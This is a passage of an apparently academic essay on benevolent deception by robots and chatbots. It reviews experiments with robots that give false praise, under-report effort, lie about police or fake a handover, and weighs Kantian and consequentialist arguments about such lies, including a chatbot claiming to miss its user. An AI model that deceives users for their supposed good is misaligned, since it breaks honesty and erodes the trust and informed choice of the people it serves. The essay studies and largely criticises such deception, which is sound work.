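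The children may have understood the explanation and kept playing, as adults still care about a film after seeing how it was made, so the study does not prove that the explanation failed. Turkle herself remarks that seeing a scan of someone's brain does not stop us from relating to that person, which Danaher could cite in support of ethical behaviourism. But Babel and colleagues cite the philosopher B. Marchegiani, who argues that users who know what a chatbot is can still hold false beliefs about it, and that these beliefs can lead them to apply social norms that do not fit. Someone might feel rude for ending a conversation or obliged to return a favour.

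The usual notice, "You are talking to an AI," also omits what the user most needs to know, which is whether there is any evidence that the AI misses her and whether the company earns more if she stays. A notice that covered both would be more honest, but she might still feel guilty about logging off, so removing the AI's statement that it misses her would work better than correcting it.

Sharkey and Sharkey point out that constant reminders that Paro is a robot could spoil the comfort that justifies using it. A resident with dementia may also forget each reminder. Her relatives can remember, however, and one of the more serious risks is that they will believe Paro can replace their visits. A care home could tell them plainly that it does not, without disturbing the resident.

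## What experiments show about helpful robot deception

Many of the arguments about Paro and the rehabilitation robot rest on factual assumptions. If false praise doesn't help a patient, no benefit offsets the deception, and even a real benefit may be short-lived if she stops trusting the robot once she finds out. Esposito and colleagues searched for experiments in which researchers had programmed a robot to deceive people and measured the effects on them. By March 2024 they had found 16, published between 2010 and 2023, with 2,663 participants in total. A single survey accounted for 1,565 of them, and seven of the other studies had fewer than 40 each.

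The reviewers did not pool the results in a meta-analysis because the experiments measured such different outcomes, from memory scores to donations to a robot. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. They also found that researchers had paid little attention to deception meant to help the person deceived. In several experiments, the robot cheated at a game, disguised where it was about to move or blamed its human partner for its own mistake.

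### Whether the deceived person benefits

Shim and Arkin came closest to testing the rehabilitation robot. Their 34 participants, aged 58 to 95, sorted pills into weekly organisers, a common exercise for people with Parkinson's disease. Ten times during the task, they heard a recorded string of letters and had to name the third letter from the end. After each answer, a small humanoid robot made a happy or a disappointed gesture. For half of the participants, the gestures were always accurate. For the other half, the robot also made happy gestures after wrong answers once a participant had made more than two mistakes. These participants saw an average of about two false happy gestures.

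The false praise did not improve scores. The deceived group answered 5.3 questions correctly on average and the other group 6.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the deceived group reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. Shim and Arkin give p-values for these results rather than effect sizes. With 17 people in each group, the p-values correspond to differences of roughly 0.7 to 1 standard deviation, which would be large, but such small groups allow only a rough estimate. Shim and Arkin compared the groups on six workload questions, and after the usual correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in effort would remain statistically significant.

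Shim and Arkin read the lower ratings as a sign that the deceived participants were more engaged, but the participants may just as well have relaxed because they thought they were doing well. Less frustration helps a patient who is likely to give up on an exercise because it upsets her. But if the deception is meant to make her push harder, less effort is the opposite of what the designer wants. This experiment does not support Esposito and colleagues' conclusion that deceptions such as exaggerated praise led people to greater effort or persistence.

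Money may also have affected the result. The researchers told participants they would earn $15, $10 or $5 depending on their speed and mistakes, although everyone received the full amount. The false gestures began at about the point where another mistake would have reduced the payment from $10 to $5 under the announced rules. People who saw the robot celebrate may have felt calmer partly because they thought they were keeping their money.

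Each participant also did the task with the robot replaced by a screen that turned green or red. Participants rated the robot's feedback as more helpful and slightly more trustworthy (4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the screen), and one mentioned "a sense of wanting to please the robot." A robot's body may therefore make its feedback more persuasive, whether or not it is true.

An exercise study by Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, in *Assessing and addressing ethical risk from anthropomorphism and deception*, provides better evidence of a change in behaviour. As Esposito and colleagues describe it in their review, one robot told people how pleased and excited it was to work with them, another claimed to share their preferences, such as exercising alone, and a neutral robot made no social conversation. People did significantly more voluntary repetitions with the sociable robots than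 with the neutral one, though the review does not report how many more.

The neutral robot made no false claims, but it also was not friendly, so we cannot tell whether people exercised more because of the other robot's false claims or its company. Testing an honest, friendly robot would help separate the two. Such a robot could chat about the exercises or tell a patient that her physiotherapist will be glad to see her progress.

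Winkle and colleagues conclude that human-like behaviour is important to how well such robots work and carries relatively low ethical risk. Most of their participants considered the robots either not deceptive or acceptably deceptive, often because the robots were obviously machines. However, people gave the sociable robots more responsibility for advising patients, which may be an early sign of the misplaced confidence in robots that worries Sharkey and Sharkey.

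People might also do better because they believe a machine is helping them, as patients sometimes feel better after taking a sugar pill. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes two online experiments that tested this with software. For the first, the researchers recruited 369 people and analysed the results of 255, all of whom unscrambled the same 20 words. They told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty, another that the system would adjust it according to their mistakes, and a further group that an AI would detect their stress through the webcam. In reality, nothing adjusted the difficulty for anyone.

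People who heard about the mistake-based system expected to do better than the group without help, and afterwards rated their own performance higher. Both effects were fairly small (r = 0.24 and r = 0.17). The webcam story made no significant difference to either rating. The group without help solved 70.6 percent of the puzzles, compared with 71.1 percent for the mistake-based story and 67.6 percent for the webcam story, but these differences were not significant.

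The second experiment was more sensitive because each person served as their own comparison. Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75, who each attempted 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it. Participants expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI (d = 0.32). Afterwards they still thought they had done better with it, but they had solved 61.2 percent of the puzzles with it and 60.8 percent without it.

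Kosch and colleagues report that people who expected more from the AI tended to perform better with it (r = 0.28). This is weak evidence that belief improves performance, since average performance did not change. Practice could also explain the correlation, because people who used the AI in the second half of the session may have already gained both confidence and skill. The more reliable finding is that people can sincerely believe software helped them when it did nothing. A company that asked former users whether they approved of a deception could therefore get a favourable answer about a worthless product.

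*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, reports that two earlier studies found more tangible gains. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people can get better results with an AI adviser when it overstates its confidence. Brewer and colleagues found that people tried harder when a rehabilitation display understated their effort, which is the main assumption behind the robot that under-reports force. Participants in both studies did not know about the distortion while using the system.

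### What happens to trust

Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard tested how people respond to learning that a robot has deceived them, using a driving simulation with 20 people in a laboratory and 341 online. According to Esposito and colleagues, a robotic assistant lied to the drivers about the presence of police. After the drivers learned of the lie, the robot either did not apologise or made one of several apologies, including an emotional one and one that explained its reasons. The drivers' trust in the robot fell regardless of what it said.

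Among the online participants, the apology that did not admit to the lie affected trust differently from the others, but the review is unclear about whether it reduced trust more or less. If it preserved the most trust, companies would have a reason not to admit to such lies.

Most of the research that Melo Cruz and colleagues survey has found that people trust a robot less, and want less to do with it, after discovering that it deceived them. Some of this loss of trust has little to do with dishonesty. In one study from Esposito and colleagues' review, a robot gave wrong suggestions to people playing a memory card game, who came to see it as less reliable. They would probably have reached the same conclusion about an honest robot that gave bad advice. In another study from that review, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner, and the 14 participants then entrusted it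 with less in a game played for tokens. That is a clearer reaction to a lie, but the lie was at the participants' expense, so we can't infer from it how people would react to a robot that had lied for their benefit.

In one experiment, a robot refereed a game of whack-a-mole among 24 students and secretly awarded close rounds to whoever had lost the most. Players' trust fell if the robot refereed honestly first and then began to even out the wins, and it rose if the order was reversed. Learning about the trick did not make them less willing to play again, and players who thought of themselves as slow found the balanced game more motivating. However, the robot gave away rounds that faster players had won, so those players were deceived for someone else's benefit.

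In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) tested a deception that people discover within seconds. They built a robot arm that imitates the street vendors who hold out an ice cream cone and whisk it away as the customer reaches for it. They recruited 91 people and analysed results from 90. Each person took an imitation cone from the robot twice, once directly and once after a series of feints, in random order. The researchers had not told them to expect tricks.

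People enjoyed the feints but trusted the robot less. Kim and colleagues measure the size of each effect with partial eta squared, for which 0.14 counts as large. It is roughly the share of the variation in people's ratings that the feints explain once other factors are set aside.

| Rating | Effect of the feints | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
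| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |

Making the feints half as long for some people and twice as long for others did not significantly change the ratings.

The fall in perceived reliability may be accurate, since a robot that keeps pulling the cone away is less reliable at handing it over. The fall in perceived benevolence is more surprising because the tricks were harmless and the researchers meant them to be fun. A vendor's customers usually recognise the routine, whereas these participants had expected an ordinary handover. Designers cannot assume that people will recognise the good intentions behind a deception, even when they enjoy the result.

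Warning people beforehand has a drawback too, because it can make them trust the robot less. Melo Cruz and colleagues cite research in which this happened after a robot merely suggested that it could lie, even though people never saw it lie. This is a problem for the version of the rehabilitation robot whose patient agrees in advance to some false readings, because asking for her agreement may make her doubt the true readings too.

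In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose a compromise in which a robot gives away its own lies through human-like signs that seem involuntary, such as fidgeting. They plan to test this with students in a problem-solving game and hope it will limit the loss of trust. But they report that such signs are unreliable guides to lying in humans. A patient would still be deceived unless they noticed and understood the fidgeting, and then they would stop believing the robot's false reading. The robot would also be faking nervousness to seem more honest.

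### Whether people find it acceptable

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero and colleagues wrote a short story for each of Danaher's three kinds of deception and asked 498 people online to judge one each. The news article *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* describes the same study. The approval figures below are average ratings, not the percentage of people who approved.

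| Story | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Thought only the robot was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state: a care robot tells Maria, an elderly woman, that her dead husband is still alive | +22.7 | 62.4 | 79% |
| Hidden state: a cleaning robot secretly records people in a rented home | −74.6 | 78.3 | 20% |
| Superficial state: a shop robot says it is in pain while helping to move something heavy | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75% |

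People considered the lie to Maria and the claim of pain about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points, so they were evidently judging something besides how deceptive the robot was. When the researchers asked how they would justify the lie, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing Maria's feelings. Opinions about the lie varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so there was a good deal of disapproval despite the positive average.

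The results seem to support Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the worst kind, but the stories also differ in who benefits. The care robot lies for Maria's sake, while the recording serves the property owner and the claim of pain leaves another employee with more work. With only one story for each kind of deception, we cannot tell whether people object to hidden functions themselves or to spying on guests for someone else's benefit. A study could separate these explanations with a story about a robot that secretly monitors a frail guest so it can call for help if she falls.

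Participants may not all have been judging the same behaviour. When the researchers asked which behaviour they had in mind, 60 to 72 percent, depending on the story, explicitly named the intended deception.

For the secret recording, about 80 percent of people said that someone besides the robot was deceptive. Most of them named the property's owner or manager, and only 16 people named the programmer or creator. For the other two stories, most people said that only the robot was deceptive. Of those who remarked that the shop robot was just following its programming, 62 percent still did not call anyone else deceptive. If customers think the same way, they may blame the robot for a well-meant lie that a company designed.

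Melo Cruz and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Penn State asked how risk and the deceived person's age affect people's judgements. They ran three online surveys in early 2023 and kept the responses of 246 American adults. The first survey described a human deceiver, the second described a robot, and the third added videos of the robot to every scenario except the one about swimming.

| Share of answers accepting the deception | Human | Robot, text only | Robot, with videos |
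|---|---|---|---|
| False encouragement for a 70-year-old learning to sort pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Falsely promising to catch a child who jumps into deep water | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video) |
| Letting a 70-year-old win a board game | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Letting a child win a board game | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Most answers were against deception where a mistake could cause serious injury, while opinions on deception in the board games were more favourable or evenly divided. The most common objection to false encouragement with pills was that errors could be fatal. Some people objected to letting the 70-year-old win as patronising, while objections to letting the child win were more often about the child learning to play or to lose gracefully.

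Each person judged several versions of a scenario, so the percentages are shares of answers rather than people. The tests of whether a majority accepted or opposed deception assume those answers are independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The effect of age is hard to isolate. When the learner was calm and doing well, 30 percent of people in the human survey would deceive only the child and 8 percent only the older adult, and the pattern was similar in the robot surveys. But the child was learning to swim and the older adult was sorting pills, so the difference may come from the tasks. When both learners were frustrated, there was no significant difference. Age also had no consistent effect in the board game, where the task was the same for both. Melo Cruz and colleagues warn against comparing their scenarios directly, since small differences in wording could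 affect the answers.

The researchers conclude that people judge deception by robots and by humans similarly. But acceptance of letting a child win a board game fell from 71 to 51 percent when a robot replaced the human, which suggests otherwise. Perhaps people see letting a child win as part of a relationship that a robot does not have, but the surveys did not test this.

The pill scenario resembles Shim and Arkin's experiment, in which false praise seemed to make people less frustrated. At least three-quarters of the survey answers rejected such praise. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the robot's gestures in the experiment were about the letters and so could not hide a dangerous mistake with the pills. A robot could be generous about a patient's effort while still being strict about her medication.

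Shim and Arkin's participants were undecided about robot deception in general, but slightly more accepting of it when the question named a setting, such as medicine or search and rescue.

### From the laboratory to a product

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the story-based surveys involved no robot, whereas a patient might use a rehabilitation robot for months. A deception may stop working over that time. In one experiment from Esposito and colleagues' review, a robot arm first made an exaggerated move towards the wrong object, and people learned to recognize the trick after several rounds. A patient could notice that the display disagreed with how tired her arm felt.

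The experiments also largely leave out the people most likely to receive helpful deception. Shim and Arkin adapted their task from Parkinson's disease treatment, but they recruited from the general older population, and about 70 percent of their participants had a university degree. Kosch and colleagues excluded the roughly one-fifth of people in each experiment who misunderstood the descriptions of the system. That makes sense when testing how a description affects people who understand it. But a company cannot exclude confused customers, and a misleading description may affect them most.

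None of the deceivers in these experiments was trying to sell anything. Kosch and colleagues told participants the truth at the end and let them withdraw their data, which few companies would do with a product. Kim and colleagues did ask how much people would pay for an ice cream served by the robot. Overall, the feints made no difference to the amount. But people who had experienced the longest feints would pay an average of $9.87 after the feints and $4.59 after a direct handover. Kim and colleagues advise caution because the answers varied so much, but the result raises the possibility that deception could reduce trust in a product and still increase what people will pay for it.

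Recent chatbot research also leaves open whether misleading people can help them. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments measured only how far a chatbot can influence people.

A proper trial of the rehabilitation robot would compare three groups of patients over a full course of treatment. One group would see accurate readings, another would see accurate readings with encouragement, and the third would see readings that were too low. Therapists who did not know each patient's group would measure recovery. The low readings would have to produce better results than accurate readings with encouragement, since even a large improvement over accurate readings alone might come from the attention. At the end, the researchers would show patients their true results, ask whether they would have agreed to the deception, and see whether they still wanted to rent the robot.

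## The objection that good ends do not justify deceptive means

Even if a trial showed that low readings speed up recovery, some critics would still object to the rehabilitation robot because they think a good result does not make up for misleading the patient. The idea is centuries old. According to Pacific Standard, Thomas Aquinas divided lies into malicious, joking and helpful ones and held that only malicious lies were mortal sins. He considered helpful lies pardonable, but still sins.

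Stated in full, the argument against benevolent deception has three premises:

1. Deception steers a user by means of a belief that she had no chance to accept or reject.
2. Steering her in this way treats her merely as a means, or at least fails to respect her as someone who can reason.
3. Treating a person like that is wrong, whatever good comes of it.

### How deception uses people

The argument comes mainly from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never use people merely as means to our ends. O'Neill (2004), in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, gives the example of someone cashing a cheque, who uses the bank teller to get money while the teller uses the customer to earn a living. Neither uses the other merely as a means, because both agree to the arrangement. In O'Neill's account, we use people merely as means when we involve them in a scheme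 to which they could not in principle consent. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he will not. The lender cannot consent to this because she does not know what he is really doing.

Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that a lender who sees through a false promise to repay, but hands over the money anyway, has not accepted a false promise. The lender has either made a gift or pretended to be taken in. A false promise works only on someone who does not recognise it, so nobody can knowingly agree to one. People can agree to something only if they know what is going on and have some power over it, and deception takes away that knowledge just as force takes away that power. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant found deception especially horrifying because it operates through the victim's own thinking, with the liar working out which belief will produce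 the desired action and then supplying it.

The engineers of the rehabilitation robot reason similarly when they choose which number to show. Their method works better when the patient watches the screen more carefully.

The patient's wish to recover is not a sufficient answer to this objection. Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, imagines someone who steals your voter registration card and votes in your place for the candidate you would have chosen. The result is the same, but you did not get to vote. Korsgaard considers lies told for a person's own good worse in one respect than other lies, because people have a special right to decide about their own good.

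The argument can also cover companies. O'Neill says that Kantian ethics applies most naturally to individuals but extends to corporations, since they have procedures for making decisions, and that having a job does not entitle anyone to use others as mere means. People also cannot describe their intentions selectively, because their intentions include the normal and predictable results of their actions. A company whose method depends on a false reading therefore cannot say that it intended only to motivate the patient. The argument is harder to apply to a chatbot whose words no employee chose, and O'Neill concedes that deception is difficult to identify in complicated institutions.

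### Agreeing in advance to be deceived

Some deceptions, like the telephone exchange's wrong numbers, barely change what people do next, so the first premise fits that case badly. It may still fit callers' undeserved confidence in the network, which could have affected whether they complained.

A more general reply is that people can agree to a deception before it happens. Pacific Standard mentions a personal trainer who covers a treadmill's display so a client will run faster than she thought she could. If the client has asked for help getting past her limits, she seems to have accepted the method as well as the goal.

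Korsgaard answers that agreeing to remain uninformed is different from agreeing to be deceived. I can tell my doctor not to reveal that I am fatally ill, even if I ask. But if I later ask, I cannot be certain that the answer is true. And if I agree that someone may lie to me, without specifying what about, it is doubtful that I will keep trusting that person.

By this distinction the trainer does nothing wrong, because the client can see that the display is covered and is aware that she does not know her speed. The trainer would deceive her by saying that the speed was the same as yesterday's when it was higher. The rehabilitation robot whose patient has agreed to some false readings is an intermediate case, because the patient knows that the robot sometimes misleads her but does not know when.

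Whether the patient's agreement counts depends on what she has to agree to. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, notes that Korsgaard asks whether a person could consent to the action, while O'Neill asks whether she could consent to the principle behind it. The patient can't consent to today's false reading, because it won't fool her if she knows it is false. She can consent to a policy of lowering some readings, particularly if she can end it whenever she likes. It seems more sensible to ask whether she could consent to the policy. Someone who tells her friends that she loves surprise parties has given them all the permission they need, although she could not agree to any particular party without spoiling the surprise.

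Kleingeld rejects both tests and argues that using someone is acceptable only if one makes it conditional, as a matter of principle, on that person's genuine consent. In one of her examples, a dictator forces members of a persecuted group into dangerous medical experiments, and one of them approves because the results may help humanity. His approval makes little moral difference, because the dictator would have gone ahead without it. A company commits a much milder version of the same fault if it asks patients to accept false readings but also lowers the readings of those who refuse. It then fails to respect even the patients who agreed.

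Consent may not always be enough. *Never Merely as a Means* argues that Kant recognised some duties that hold whether or not the other person consents. Still, nothing about the rehabilitation robot suggests such a duty, and real prior consent probably does defeat the objection there. The objection still applies to products that do not ask for consent. The lift company did not ask anyone about its placebo button, and few companion chatbots ask whether a user would like to hear unfounded claims of affection.

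### Whether the deceived person loses her choice

Other critics doubt that deception undermines autonomy, even when the target has not consented to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Sarah Buss argues that deceivers and manipulators usually depend on their targets making a choice, so they do not take that choice away. Buss adds that an autonomous person would not reject all such influence, since much of it occurs in courtship and people value the result.

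The entry suggests the reply that a person with false beliefs may keep her values and her ability to reason, but becomes less able to achieve what she has chosen. This reply fits the patient whose robot tricks her into renewing her rental, but it fits poorly when the robot helps a patient regain the use of her hand, because her false belief makes her more able to achieve what she has chosen. A critic of that robot has to argue, as in the voting example, that she lost the choice of method even though she got the result she wanted.

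As Kleingeld describes it, Derek Parfit takes Kant to forbid only treatment to which a person could not *rationally* consent. This interpretation would allow the robot's method, because a patient who knew all the facts could rationally accept low readings. Kleingeld objects that Kant nowhere permits theft or false promises on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed. Parfit himself thinks the principle is too permissive. He argues that it would let someone push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, because the man could rationally agree to die for them. A company that relied on this principle would replace the patient's decision with its own estimate of what a reasonable patient would decide.

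The patient may also have a complaint that has little to do with autonomy. *Paternalistic persuasion* describes two explanations of what is wrong with paternalism. One is that it interferes with a person's freedom to act on her own wishes, and the other is that it insults her by treating her like a child who cannot understand what is good for her. The paper favors the first, but only the second explains why a patient who has recovered fully, with all her options intact, may still mind that her therapists thought she couldn't cope with the right number.

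### The fake bus stop

Respecting someone as a reasoner assumes that she can reason about the matter at hand. The fake bus stop outside the Benrath Senior Center in Düsseldorf is meant for people with dementia, who often cannot. In *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?*, Lorey (2019) explains that German care homes introduced such stops because residents who wander can get lost or walk into traffic. Some homes add real signs and timetables, while others post their own daily schedule instead, which makes the stop less deceptive.

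Korsgaard's account can allow this. She permits paternalistic lies only where we would also permit paternalistic force, which is with people who cannot reason or whose reason is severely impaired. The best justifications are protecting such people from physical harm and helping them to develop or regain their autonomy. If a confused resident were about to walk into a busy road, a nurse could take her by the arm and stop her. On Korsgaard's view, the nurse may also use a deception that has the same effect, and stopping the resident with a bench is gentler than gripping her arm.

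Lorey reads Kant as forbidding every deception and reports that J. Graf-Wäspe, working from a similar theory, rejects the bus stop because it is meant to deceive and deceiving is bad in itself. Korsgaard's version is more useful here because she explains what people lose when they are deceived, and therefore why someone who could not have weighed the danger anyway loses less.

Some of the realistic alternatives to deception are no better. Care homes often give agitated residents antipsychotic drugs, which raise the risk of infection and death and can cause sedation and symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease. Some homes track residents electronically or fit doors too heavy for them to open. Others disguise the exits, which is also deceptive.

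Even so, a resident who misunderstands traffic may still understand much else. She wants to go home, and a carer could ask her about home instead of leaving her to wait at a fake bus stop. Some residents see through the trick, which Lorey warns can distress them. Visitors may pity or mock the people sitting there, so Lorey advises against putting a stop in a corridor or entrance hall. She also objects to carers saying that the bus will come in a few minutes, because this turns a misleading object into a lie. When she wrote, no studies had measured whether the stops helped or harmed anyone. The case for them therefore rests on a plausible guess, and a home that uses one ought to monitor how it affects residents.

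The exception for people who cannot reason is narrow. Korsgaard tells the story of a physician who told a patient he had a terrible illness and would probably die. The patient went home and killed himself, and the physician resolved never again to tell the truth about such matters. Despair may have made the patient incapable of deciding, but the physician may have had no evidence of that except his own disagreement with the patient's decision. Korsgaard calls it cheating, or a loss of nerve, to treat disagreement as proof of incapacity.

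The rehabilitation patient does not fall under the exception either. She has bad habits and too little confidence, but she can understand an explanation of both. A therapist may not strap her to the machine until she has pushed hard enough, so by Korsgaard's standard a therapist may not trick her into doing it. Korsgaard does allow encouraging lies to children, who need confidence to become independent adults, but her reason depends both on the lies helping them and on children being unable to reason fully. Lies may also help the patient gain the confidence she needs, but she can reason fully.

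Comparing lies to force is easier to accept when we consider small uses of force, such as steering a distracted friend around a puddle by the elbow or holding a drunk friend's car keys out of reach. The comparison may otherwise seem far too strict, because most people would lie about liking a present without thinking that they could use force for the same purpose. Small deceptions may be no worse than small uses of force, but the patient's robot misleads her repeatedly for months about her own body.

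### The murderer at the door

The third premise is that no good result can justify treating someone merely as a means. Kant defended a similarly strict view of lying in a 1797 essay. In his example, a murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend, his intended victim, is inside. According to Timmermann's (2025) summary in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, you must answer truthfully even if only a lie could save your friend. Kant added that if you say your friend is out, and he has slipped out without your knowledge and meets the murderer in the street, you may be answerable for his death. Interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse".

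Kant concluded that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim, and Korsgaard tries to show that Kant's theory can allow the lie. One of Kant's tests asks whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it. Most lies fail, because people would stop believing them. The lie to the murderer passes because he assumes you don't know he is a murderer, so he would expect an honest answer even if everyone lied to murderers. Korsgaard thinks that Kant's ban on using people as mere means is stricter and rules out all lies, but she treats it as an ideal for people who deal honestly with one another. Someone facing evil may depart from it but should keep it as a goal.

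Korsgaard's defence shows that one can reject the absolute form of the third premise and keep the rest of the argument. However, it does little to justify benevolent deception. The murderer makes it permissible to lie to him by concealing his purpose, but the patient has deceived nobody. The lie to the murderer also protects a third person from him.

Another of Korsgaard's examples is closer to a benevolent product. A philanthropist goes from house to house pretending to conduct a survey, because he wants to find people who deserve his money. If you know this, you could get some of the money by lying. Korsgaard cannot show that your lie would be impermissible, since the philanthropist has also given up the protection against lies that honest people have. She thinks it would be better, though, to tell him that you know about the pretense. A company that deceives its users for their own good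 is in a similar position. A patient who finds out about the false readings may see no reason to tell the robot truthfully how many exercises she did at home.

### Can enough good outweigh the wrong?

Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reject the third premise. O'Neill notes that utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, see nothing wrong with using someone as a mere means if no other action would produce a happier result. On this view, the rehabilitation robot's deception is justified if it does more good than any alternative, counting the distress of patients who find out.

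Korsgaard argues that consequentialists cannot properly explain why lying to people for their own good is usually wrong. They tend to explain it by saying that people are the best judges of what is good for them. But if what is good for someone is a matter of fact, there should be experts on it, and an expert would often know better than that person. The difficulty is greatest in health care, where a physiotherapist knows more about damaged tendons than most patients do. Consequentialism would then allow experts to deceive everyone else in many cases. Its defenders can answer that knowing about tendons is not the same as knowing what a patient cares about, and that widespread lying would do great damage in the long run.

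Korsgaard also thinks that consequentialists have trouble explaining regret. People often feel that they owe an apology even for a justified lie. But if the lie was simply the best action available, there is nothing to apologise for. A consequentialist might call the feeling a useful habit that keeps people from lying too readily. That is possible, but it does not match how the feeling seems to those who have it.

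Threshold views avoid both extremes by holding that deception is wrong even when it does some good, but becomes permissible when enough is at stake. Korsgaard objects that this leaves unclear how bad the consequences have to be, and why slightly bad consequences can't justify a lie if very bad ones can. Neither objection seems decisive. Doctors and judges apply vague thresholds all the time, for instance in deciding when someone is too ill to refuse treatment. And preventing a large harm can outweigh the wrong of deception even if preventing a small one does not.

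A threshold is probably the best replacement for the third premise, and it can be higher for some deceptions than for others. A placebo button in a lift misleads a passenger for a few seconds about something trivial, so a small benefit might be enough. A chatbot that falsely says it would miss a suicidal user makes a much more serious claim, but the user's life may depend on it. The unannounced rehabilitation robot is harder to justify. Recovering the use of a hand months sooner is a large benefit, but there is no emergency, so the therapist has time to ask the patient first.

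The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* raises a more basic doubt about whether treating people merely as means is typically a wrong action or only a bad attitude towards them. If it is only an attitude, a robot's engineers might be disrespectful but do nothing wrong by lowering the readings. The patient would probably disagree, since she is complaining about the false number, not how the engineers felt about her.

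### When an honest method would do

Someone who finds Kant unconvincing can still object that a deception is unnecessary. If an honest method works nearly as well, a designer has little reason to mislead anyone. A consequentialist should agree, because deception carries the risk of being discovered.

Placebos provide the best evidence that deception is not always needed to produce a benefit. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues tested doctors' long-held assumption that a placebo works only if the patient thinks it is medicine. They studied 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. One group got pills and was told that they were inert, but that placebos can have real effects through the connection between mind and body. The other group got no pills but the same amount of attention. After three weeks, 59 percent of the pill group reported adequate relief, compared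 with 35 percent of the others.

That trial compared an open placebo with no placebo, so it could not show whether a placebo helps less when patients know what it is. Anthony Lembo, Kaptchuk and colleagues compared open and concealed placebos in 2021 with 262 patients. Some knowingly took a placebo, some took pills that they knew might be either a placebo or peppermint oil, and some took no pills. Over six weeks, symptoms improved by an average of 91 points on a 500-point scale with the open placebo, 100 with the concealed one and 52 with no pills. The difference between the two placebos was small enough to be due to chance.

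These results are encouraging but limited. Patients rated their own symptoms, and those given the open placebo knew that the researchers hoped it would help. Patients in the concealed group were not lied to outright, since they knew they might be taking a placebo. The trials suggest that being honest with patients loses little of the benefit when the aim is to relieve discomfort, but the robot is meant to make a patient push harder.

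The robot's designers could also try the trainer's honest method and leave the number off the screen. A patient who sees no number can't stop when she reaches her usual figure, and she believes nothing false. If a trial found that patients with blank screens recovered about as quickly as patients shown low readings, the low readings would be unnecessary. Until someone makes that comparison, a company cannot say that it had to deceive patients.

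In dementia care, deception may sometimes have no good honest substitute. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital patient who kept calling for her mother. A healthcare assistant said that her mother was at home and fine, and the patient stopped asking. The truth might have made her grieve as if for the first time. Even so, a carer can try an honest response first. Asking the patient what her mother was like, for example, might have calmed her just as well. Lorey cites advice from the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, to start as close to the whole truth as possible and move towards an untruth only if the truth is causing needless distress.

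### If everyone may deceive for good ends

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok raises another objection that does not depend on Kant. She grants that a particular deception might do good, but asks what would happen if everyone who thought so were free to deceive. She argues that people who lie tend to exaggerate the benefits and underestimate the chance of discovery, and that they rarely consider how their lies affect trust in general. Under the test she proposes, someone considering a lie should first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the moral reasons on both sides, and finally ask what a public of reasonable people, including those who might be deceived, would say about such lies. Bok distrusts the liar's own conscience as a judge, and thinks consulting like-minded colleagues is not much safer.

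Kant also had a publicity test, but it differs from Bok's. As Korsgaard explains it, a plan passes if we could announce it without defeating it. You can announce that you will lie to murderers, because each one will assume that you have not recognised him. The makers of the rehabilitation robot cannot announce that it understates effort without weakening the effect. The robot therefore does badly on Kant's test, but it might pass Bok's, since reasonable people could approve of a method that works only if patients do not know exactly when it is in use. Bok's test is fairer to products in this respect, because it depends on whether the deception has a good public defence, not on whether it would still work once exposed.

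People seem to judge a deception differently when it will be found out. In the search-and-rescue survey by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, participants were fairly receptive to giving a teammate a false but convenient explanation. Most of that support disappeared when they learned that the teammate would later discover the truth, except where the teammate was a robot. Support for blocking a teammate's route also fell. Participants had apparently approved of these deceptions partly because nobody would have to defend them.

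Hospital wards show how staff use deception when there are few limits on it. Murray worked as a nurse on two dementia wards in the north-east of England and, over 338 hours, recorded 250 untruths by 63 members of staff, counting anything short of the whole truth. Outright lies were the largest group. None of them formed part of a care plan; staff made them up on the spot. Some were kind, like the one about the mother. Others mainly helped staff complete the medication round. One nurse told a patient twice that her daughter had said she must take her tablets, and the patient let the nurse put them in her mouth but later spat them out. Two nurses told another patient that the doctor insisted he take his medication, and one added that she had taken hers, but he refused.

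Murray and colleagues think that lies can help people with moderate or severe dementia, and they do not conclude that staff should stop lying. They found that the carer's motive and manner affected how patients responded. But on those wards, the same permission covered both lies that comforted patients and lies that saved the nurses time. *Care That Matters*, another study of dementia care, describes staff who mixed medicine into yoghurt and served it to a resident who had asked for a sandwich. Each step is easy to defend as being for her health, but together they overrode her choice of lunch.

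Citing the ethicist Maartje Schermer, Lorey adds that lies can damage trust in care as a whole. A visitor who hears a nurse lie convincingly to one patient may wonder what the nurse says to others. A company could spread this effect much further by installing the same deception in every machine it sells, and it may profit from doing so.

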